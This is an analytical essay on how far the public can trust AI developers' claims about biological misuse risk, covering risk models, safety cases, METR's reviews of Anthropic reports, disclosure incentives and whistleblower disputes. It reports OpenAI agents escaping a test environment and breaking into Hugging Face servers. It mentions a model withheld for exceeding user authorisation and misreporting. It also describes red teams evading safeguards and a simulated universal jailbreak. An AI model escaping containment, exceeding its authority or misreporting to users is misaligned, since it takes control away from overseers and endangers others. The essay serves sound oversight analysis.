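Forecasters can be scored on events that come sooner, such as test results and trial outcomes, and their record on these is mixed. Most of the 2025 experts underestimated AI progress on the virology test by years. Those who predicted the Active Site trial expected the models to help more than they did.

### The case that AI adds little

Sceptics think the models exaggerate AI's role, because lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, manual skill and the wish to kill many people, and a chatbot supplies none of these. Their best example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and, by an estimate that Righetti cites, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological attacks killed nobody, although its nerve gas killed people on the Tokyo underground.

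They can also point to a long record of false alarms. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) examines the official exercises and scenarios of the early 2000s, in which terrorists spread smallpox, plague or anthrax through American cities. It calls some of them "very highly exaggerated" and others hysterical. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that nightmare scenarios dominate policy on unconventional weapons. This record is a good reason to be wary of experts' guesses about how many people want to carry out an attack. That number is also the input to Righetti's model with the least data behind it.

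Few people would attempt a catastrophic attack, which keeps the number of attempts low, but AI could still multiply that number. If one capable person in many millions would attempt an attack, ten times as many capable people would mean ten times as many attempts. Anthropic, answering sceptics in a post by its own testers, readily puts AI-assisted biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". The disagreement is about how much AI raises that low probability.

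Righetti rates getting materials as only a medium obstacle, because some suppliers of synthetic DNA do not screen their orders. He rates laboratory skill as a hard obstacle, but experts disagree about how hard, and Brent and McKelvey think written instructions can replace much of it.

His model can also be run with the sceptics' assumptions. If the graduates and others whom AI newly enables get past the practical obstacles only a tenth as often as he supposes, and AI makes nobody more likely to try, the multiplication used above gives a rise in the yearly chance from 0.17% to 0.35%, instead of to 1.4%. Most of that rise comes from the people with PhDs, because AI still doubles their success rate in this version. If AI didn't help them, the yearly chance would be about 0.22%.

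So the sceptics' argument depends on AI being of little use to trained biologists as well as to beginners. The claim is harder to defend for trained biologists, because they already have the manual skills that beginners lack, and in Anthropic's trials they wrote better plans with its models than without them.

Outside reviews that rely on developers' tests can go out of date as quickly as the tests do, so their conclusions need regular checking. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, which found that current models posed no "immediate risk". The review cited a test by OpenAI and a safety report on Anthropic's Claude 3. By April 2025, OpenAI had reversed its own assessment.

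### How small additions grow

Risk models also show that many claims about marginal risk are misleading because they consider only one developer's contribution. Suppose the baseline is Righetti's 0.15% a year and ten developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that it has added one chance in a thousand, but together they have raised the yearly chance to 1.15%, nearly eight times the baseline. If an epidemic would cost $10 trillion, the ten models add $100 billion a year to the expected loss.

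Later developers can make their claims sound better by reporting the relative increase in risk. The first release raises the risk from 0.15% to 0.25%, an increase of two-thirds. The tenth raises it from 1.05% to 1.15%, an increase of less than a tenth. Each release adds 0.1 percentage points, but the tenth developer's baseline already includes the risk added by the other nine.

Measuring in percentages hides the growth in another way. If each release raises the existing risk by 10%, the yearly chance reaches about 0.39% after ten releases and 1.0% after twenty. That is as large as the whole effect of AI coaching in Righetti's published results, even though no developer in the sequence would have reported an increase of more than 10%. The twentieth release adds about six times as much risk as the first, but developers would describe both as a 10% increase.

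Under the industry-wide standard that Anthropic recommends, a developer should argue strongly that its models will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" with known weapons. The standard does not specify a baseline for this comparison. If the baseline is the models already on the market, the standard loosens with every release. If it is a fixed point, such as the end of 2022, each developer also has to count the risk added by earlier models since then.

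Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release when attackers can already download an equally capable model. But a government that wanted to keep the yearly risk below 0.5% would have to limit the total risk from all releases. In the example with ten equal additions, the fourth release would break that limit, even though it added no more risk than the first.

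## Safety cases and outside review

A safety case combines a developer's test results, risk model and monitoring plans into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It lets an outsider see which facts the conclusion depends on. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and industries such as aerospace and healthcare took it up later. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its system meets it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

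A safety case starts with one broad claim, such as "this model does not raise the risk of a biological catastrophe above an acceptable level". The writer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and must also explain why the evidence supports each narrow claim and why the narrow claims together establish the broad one. AI researchers sometimes leave out this explanation. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why the evidence supports that claim.

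### A worked safety case for misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on an attack. The developer first turns the risk level it has stated in words into a number, such as a limit on expected deaths per year. Anthropic has not done this for known weapons.

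Next, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps toward causing harm. A red team tries to get the requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered over time. Graders score every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

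The developer then uses these times to estimate risk, with two formulas that simplify the ones in the paper:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent evading them

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

It calculates the expected harm in a world without the model and in a world with the protected model. The difference is the model's marginal risk.

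Suppose someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, and a success would kill a million people. Suppose also that only attackers who persist long enough can succeed, and that they have a 10% chance.

| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 days | 1% | 100 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 days | 50% | 5,000 |
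| Model with safeguards | 120 days | 5% | 500 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 4,900 expected deaths a year. With them, it adds 400.

The red team contributed one figure to this result, the 90 days that an attacker spends evading safeguards. If real attackers needed only 30 days, and a quarter of them would persist for the resulting 60 days, the protected model would add 2,400 deaths a year, six times as many as in the original result.

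Experts guessed the share of attackers who persist, and no red team can measure it. The model would add 900 deaths a year if either 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, lasted 120 days or the model's existence doubled the number of attempts. Righetti allowed for a doubling among people without PhDs, but Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts stays fixed and that AI affects risk only by saving attackers time. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

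Safeguards can also fail after release, so the red team keeps working while the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that restricted access within one month would stay below the limit. The choice of one month is arbitrary, and the month starts only when someone notices the problem.

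### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

The table lists the main claims in the example, with the evidence that Clymer and colleagues offer for each.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests resemble those of a real attacker | Expert judgement |
| The red team is more skilled than novice attackers and tries hard | Technical credentials, large rewards, no shares in the company |
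| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two, and expert judgement |
| The risk model does not understate the risk | Expert judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its written policies, and the belief that no outsider is likely to be able and motivated to remove them |

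Much of this evidence is expert judgement, so the safety case is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. But critics can see where the case relies on judgement and challenge each judgement separately, which they can't do with a bare rating.

The claim about the tested safeguards depends heavily on how often the developer fixes jailbreaks. In the example, the developer fixes them once a day in normal use, but during testing it also fixes them after every three successful requests. This makes the tested safeguards stronger than the real ones, unless an attacker gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The experts in the example assume that an attacker doesn't. Anthropic is less sure, because it worries that someone might extract a detailed plan in one sitting.

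The last claim has the least support. Clymer and colleagues considered whether an outsider might remove the safeguards, but Anthropic's own software turned off the company's classifiers for contractors, a possibility that Anthropic's February misuse argument did not cover.

Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally more helpful than having none. They warn that making every assumption cautious may produce a false alarm that burdens developers for no benefit. Their method works poorly for harms that an attacker could cause within days or with a handful of answers.

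### How confident anyone can be

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how sure a decision-maker could be that the argument in a safety case is right. They studied an inability argument about cyberattacks, according to which a model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and poses no risk of novel ones.

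Confidence in an argument is different from the risk that the argument describes. A weather forecaster whose past forecasts were right 95% of the time might predict a sunny day. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability, not the weather. In the argument-error formula, the 95% corresponds to P(A), the probability that the reasoning is sound.

Barrett and colleagues took a small part of the cyber argument, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component:

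0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a safety case depended on seven independent parts all being correct, and the developer had 95% confidence in each, its confidence in the whole case would be about 70%. A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 50, the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole.

Even 95% overall confidence in a safety case is too low to support a claim that the yearly risk is one in a million, because the 5% chance that the case is wrong could easily add more risk than that.

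The 99.3% requirement assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion fails if any one of them does. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer might do better by supporting the same claim with several different arguments. The developer could also make a weaker claim, such as "the chance of harm above a stated amount is at most 1%", which is easier to defend than "there is no risk" and more informative to the public.

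Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the confidence figures in a safety case. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In aviation and car manufacturing, engineering standards specify how much checking is enough for a given level of danger. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough.

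### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as a formality, a practice engineers call "paper safety".

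Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages such failures. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to start by looking for ways the system could cause harm. An AI developer that wants to release a finished model faces the same temptation.

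Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. Defenders of safety cases in AI have a similar answer to Leveson. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding flaws in the case, which should reduce confirmation bias, provided that the developer has to respond to what they find.

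Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs for a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and testing is only one step.

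For biological misuse, a developer writing a full-life safety case would have to explain why it gave the model dangerous knowledge and whether it could have left that knowledge out of the training data. The example by Clymer and colleagues covers the period after release well, but it starts with a model that already has the dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases. Misuse is at least partly a security problem, because attackers look for whatever the safety case leaves out.

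Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that the effort should go into gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. Both agree that a document written at the end to justify a decision is worth little.

A newer worry is that nobody may understand the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that developers are making decisions under growing time pressure and that AI increasingly writes the paperwork. A coherent safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but a language model can now produce one without anyone understanding the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves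 a release should state what they do and don't understand, and take tests to check this. The researchers have designed such tests but not yet given them to anyone.

### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic's risk reports are not full safety cases, but they contain similar arguments, and METR has reviewed several of them. Its most critical review covered the section on automated research, which deals with the danger that AI could take over scientific work and greatly speed it up. METR says in a footnote that it did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The review is still relevant to misuse claims because it shows how well Anthropic supported a "very low" rating in a case that outsiders could examine.

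Most of Anthropic's tests for this danger had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Each said whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have thought the chance was 49%.

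Five of the 16 employees surveyed did not give reassuring answers at first. Anthropic questioned those five but not the others. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. Employees were also told in the survey that the company would use it to rule the danger in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

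METR found gaps in the reasoning too. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, without giving evidence that AI research would be automated first. This matters for misuse because a model might become dangerous in biology before it could replace an AI researcher.

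METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with it if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found that the model was not capable enough and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

A misuse rating would be harder to defend this way. If a model could do a researcher's job, many users would notice and say so, but someone who used it to plan an attack would keep quiet, and any harm might come years later.

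Anthropic told METR that the respondent who had not answered the question "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct this point and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, dropping one significant objection and one minor one but keeping the others. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish both versions without redactions.

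### What the August report left out

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

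In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

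The public statement in August may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it sounded more reassuring than Anthropic's private version, and only someone with both versions could have known that. The public cannot rule out a similar difference in the misuse sections. In February, for example, Anthropic redacted one of the eight routes by which it thought an attacker might get help.

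### Who has checked the misuse sections

No outside body appears to have published a full review of the unredacted text of a misuse section. METR has concentrated on what AI systems might do by themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR (2026) did the same for Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the danger from AI agents inside their own companies. The four rivals' cooperation suggests that a joint review of their misuse claims would also be possible.

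Government institutes have instead tested individual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute attacks Anthropic's safeguards and finds jailbreaks that other testers miss. These tests are valuable evidence for one part of the argument, but they don't show whether it is complete. For example, someone attacking the classifiers through a customer's account would not discover that the classifiers were switched off for somebody else.

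MCNAIR and Mowshowitz, both outside Anthropic, have criticised its claims about biological weapons. They can find weak reasoning and missing thresholds in what the company publishes, but can't inspect its records.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. SecureBio has the most relevant expertise for a misuse review. It also created the virology test that Anthropic uses as evidence, so someone else should judge how strong that evidence is.

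Anthropic also had one of its own models review the misalignment section of the August report. The model made some criticisms, and it can check a 186-page document for contradictions much faster than a person can. But this is a weak check, and the model's criticisms deserve more attention than its approval, because Anthropic trained the model, controls what it sees, and could rerun the review if it disliked the result. The model may also have the same misalignment it is supposed to look for.

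### What a reviewer needs

METR's reviews show how much the terms can vary, even between one evaluator and one company.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (completed April 2026) | A private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Misalignment, August report (October 2026) | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
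| Automated research, August report and current pace (November 2026) | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the key evidence from the assessment |

The errors a reviewer can find depend on what the reviewer has access to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only a report can spot bad inferences in it but not facts it leaves out. For misuse, a reviewer would have to examine the systems themselves, including every way of reaching a model and the logs that show whether the classifiers were running. METR's November team had much deeper access, but it did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

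A reviewer also needs time and the right specialists. The November assessment covered one danger at one company, and it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. A misuse review would also need virologists and computer security experts. METR says it lacks expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

The right to publish matters because a veto can bias the record even if the company rarely uses it. The public would see the favourable reviews and might never learn that an unfavourable one existed. METR had some protection in the February review because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so silence at the end would have looked suspicious. Anthropic has since given up the veto. It can now demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model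 architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Independence is harder to arrange. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, though it accepted free use of the company's models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

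Gyges is right about the lack of authority. His suspicion that METR is too friendly fits less well with its published work, since METR has twice criticised how Anthropic presented its evidence. Readers have more reason to take a reviewer's agreement seriously when it sometimes disagrees in public. But we can't tell from this record how METR would behave if it expected to lose its access over a much more damaging finding. Public funding, or a fee that every developer had to pay, would remove the financial dependence, but reviewers would still rely on developers' goodwill for access unless they had a legal right to it.

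Reviewers also have to see the redacted material and tell readers how much depends on it. In November METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. He also wants Congress to see the full version.

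Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She is writing about loss of control over AI, where she considers companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, but a rating of "low" for misuse is imprecise in the same way.

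Her remedy only partly suits biological weapons, because the evidence may include working jailbreaks or details of what a model can teach an attacker. Keeping this evidence secret is easier to justify than secrecy that protects a company's commercial lead, so the public has to rely more on the reviewer's judgement. Government specialists with security clearances could examine the dangerous details, then publish the range of probabilities they consider reasonable, the kinds of access they checked, and whether the redacted evidence made the risk look higher or lower.

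## Incentives, disclosure and the law on false reassurance

Outside reviewers have checked only parts of what developers claim about misuse, so the public has only the developers' word for the rest. How far to trust it depends on what a developer gains by reassuring people and what it would lose if the reassurance proved false.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Imagine 100 developers, 80 with adequate safeguards and 20 without. All of them want customers, so they all announce that their risk is very low. A listener learns nothing from these announcements, because the chance that any one of these developers has inadequate safeguards stays at 20%.

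The announcement becomes informative if developers with bad safeguards are less willing to make it. If fear of exposure kept 15 of the 20 quiet, 85 developers would make the announcement and only five of them would have inadequate safeguards:

5 ÷ 85 ≈ 6%

A developer that cared only about money would make a false claim whenever

gain from the claim > chance of exposure × cost if exposed

Suppose a falsely reassuring report lets a company release a model on schedule, which is worth $100 million to the company. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, wouldn't deter it even if exposure were certain. A fine of $1.5 billion would deter it if the chance of exposure were above about 7%. Losing customers or staff would add to the company's losses in either case.

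A costly signal is an action that a careless developer would find too expensive to copy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, it turned away biologists who would have paid to use the model. This is better evidence that the company took the danger seriously than anything it wrote, but it doesn't show that the blocks worked.

The formula deals with lies but not with honest mistakes, and a developer can be sincerely wrong, as British ministers were about the safety of beef. Punishing carelessness might help, because it gives a company a reason to check its claims before publishing them.

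### Reasons to reassure

Release schedules put pressure on safety staff. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about this from 20 US House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could be released on time.

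The warning seems to have had merit. OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The dispute was about agents acting on their own, but people who test for biological misuse work to the same release dates.

Competition adds to the pressure. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

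A company preparing to sell shares has a further reason to sound reassuring. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Yet in August, while preparing the sale, it admitted that its filters had been off for contractors.

Candour may explain the admission, but so may legal self-interest, which also makes it believable. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could talk about danger for years at little risk to itself, but that a prospectus makes a company liable for what it tells investors. A company that will soon be liable for hiding bad news may find it safer to publish it early.

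Companies sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model because of concerns about whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and reported accurately to them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. According to the House members' letter, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October.

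These delays were costly, so they are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad test result. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and customers might have rejected it. If OpenAI delayed a model that customers wanted only because its biological safeguards weren't ready, that would be stronger evidence of how it handles misuse risks.

### The charge that developers exaggerate

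Some critics think developers make AI sound more dangerous than it is. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown in AI development. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such worries "made up". The US president and the Chinese authorities also dismissed them as fearmongering.

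Huang has a business interest too, because a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Martindale observes that Western developers of leading models favoured the slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models were much less keen. When opinions follow business interests this closely, neither side's statements should be given much weight without evidence.

One form of the charge is that warnings of danger help developers sell their models, because a model that could help someone build a weapon must be powerful and a company that warns about it looks responsible. The State of AI describes Anthropic's warnings as a way to stand out from competitors. The best historical example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The null result of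 the Active Site laboratory trial also gives the sceptics some support.

But warnings can hurt the company that gives them. Claude Fable 5, for example, came under export controls after a jailbreak. People with no AI model to sell are also worried, including the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

Some of the exaggeration also comes from journalists. In *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the Washington Examiner reported that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had described only research that could support weapons development.

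The other form of the charge is that developers gain favourable rules by frightening governments. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that the US government require the largest developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. The rules would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Small start-ups would be exempt, which is evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants to keep newcomers out.

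Anthropic suggests that a government agency should be able to act against models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. This could help Anthropic against some large rivals, because it would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. But a rule can be good for both the public and the company that proposes it, so the evidence for the danger has to be judged separately from Anthropic's motives.

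A developer can also benefit from warning that AI in general is dangerous, which makes the technology sound important, while assuring customers that its own current model is safe. Readers should therefore allow for the possibility that it may exaggerate the general danger and understate the risk from its own products. Even if Huang's complaint about the warnings is right, it is not a reason to believe a "very low" rating.

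### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document an American company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Ortutay (2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) reports that 93 of the S-1's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. According to Mills (2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), the risk section has 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's had.

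Anthropic tells investors that bad actors might use AI models to build deadly weapons. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Two months earlier, it told the public that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "low".

Anthropic's document for investors and its document for the public serve different purposes, so the milder public version doesn't show that Anthropic tells only investors the truth. US securities law requires a company to describe the important things that make its shares a risky investment, but not to say how likely each one is. If the company misstates or omits something important in the investor document, investors who lose money can sue, and the company generally can't defend itself by showing that the mistake was honest.

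Companies have an incentive to list almost every risk, because leaving out a real danger could cost them a fortune, while mentioning a remote one only adds a paragraph. Anthropic's warning about deadly weapons would be equally true whether the yearly chance of an attack were one in ten or one in a million, so it doesn't contradict the "low" rating or show that the company privately thinks the risk is high.

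In a risk report, Anthropic has to explain how much danger remains with its safeguards in place. This is much closer to what the public needs to know, but the company faces far less liability for getting it wrong.

The S-1 is more useful where Anthropic describes how its safety work could fail. Anthropic warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Its misuse rating depends on this not happening, so an outsider can reasonably ask how Anthropic would know if it had begun to happen, and what it would do.

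Securities law is stricter about problems that have already occurred. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. An AI company that knew its filters had been off would therefore risk misleading investors if it told them only that the filters might fail. But this law protects shareholders, so people hurt in a biological attack could not use it to sue the company unless they had also bought its shares, and then only for their investment losses.

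### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's employees are often the first to know that a reassuring statement is wrong. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

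OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. According to Constantin, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

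The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked information to the press or went beyond their jobs in dealing with outside groups. Each described a different incident:

| Researcher | Their account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the rules for the investigation were still being written. |
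| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. |

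Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The company has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, since its claims about misuse depend partly on preventing theft. Disappearing messages make it harder to establish what someone shared, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. Even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, employees who don't know what the three did wrong may become afraid to talk to outside experts.

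AI companies mostly decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, though Nolan (2026) slightly overstates this in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by arguing that they alone decide. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in August, and the three researchers published their letter. But OpenAI had chosen to give METR access, and the researchers wrote publicly only after losing their jobs.

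The dispute is relevant to what an outsider can infer when no employee objects to a misuse rating, although none of it concerned biological weapons. Employees' silence is mildly reassuring if those with doubts would probably speak up, but it means very little if they expect to be fired for doing so.

California law protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks from retaliation by their company if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The protection doesn't cover reports to METR, Redwood Research or a newspaper, so a protected report might lead to an official investigation without the public knowing.

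The House members asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, none of which specialises in biological weapons. The collaboration with METR had therefore survived. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*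 (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

### California's ban on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the law that deals most directly with false reassurance. It forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. "Materially" means, roughly, that the falsehood is important enough to affect what a reasonable person would conclude.

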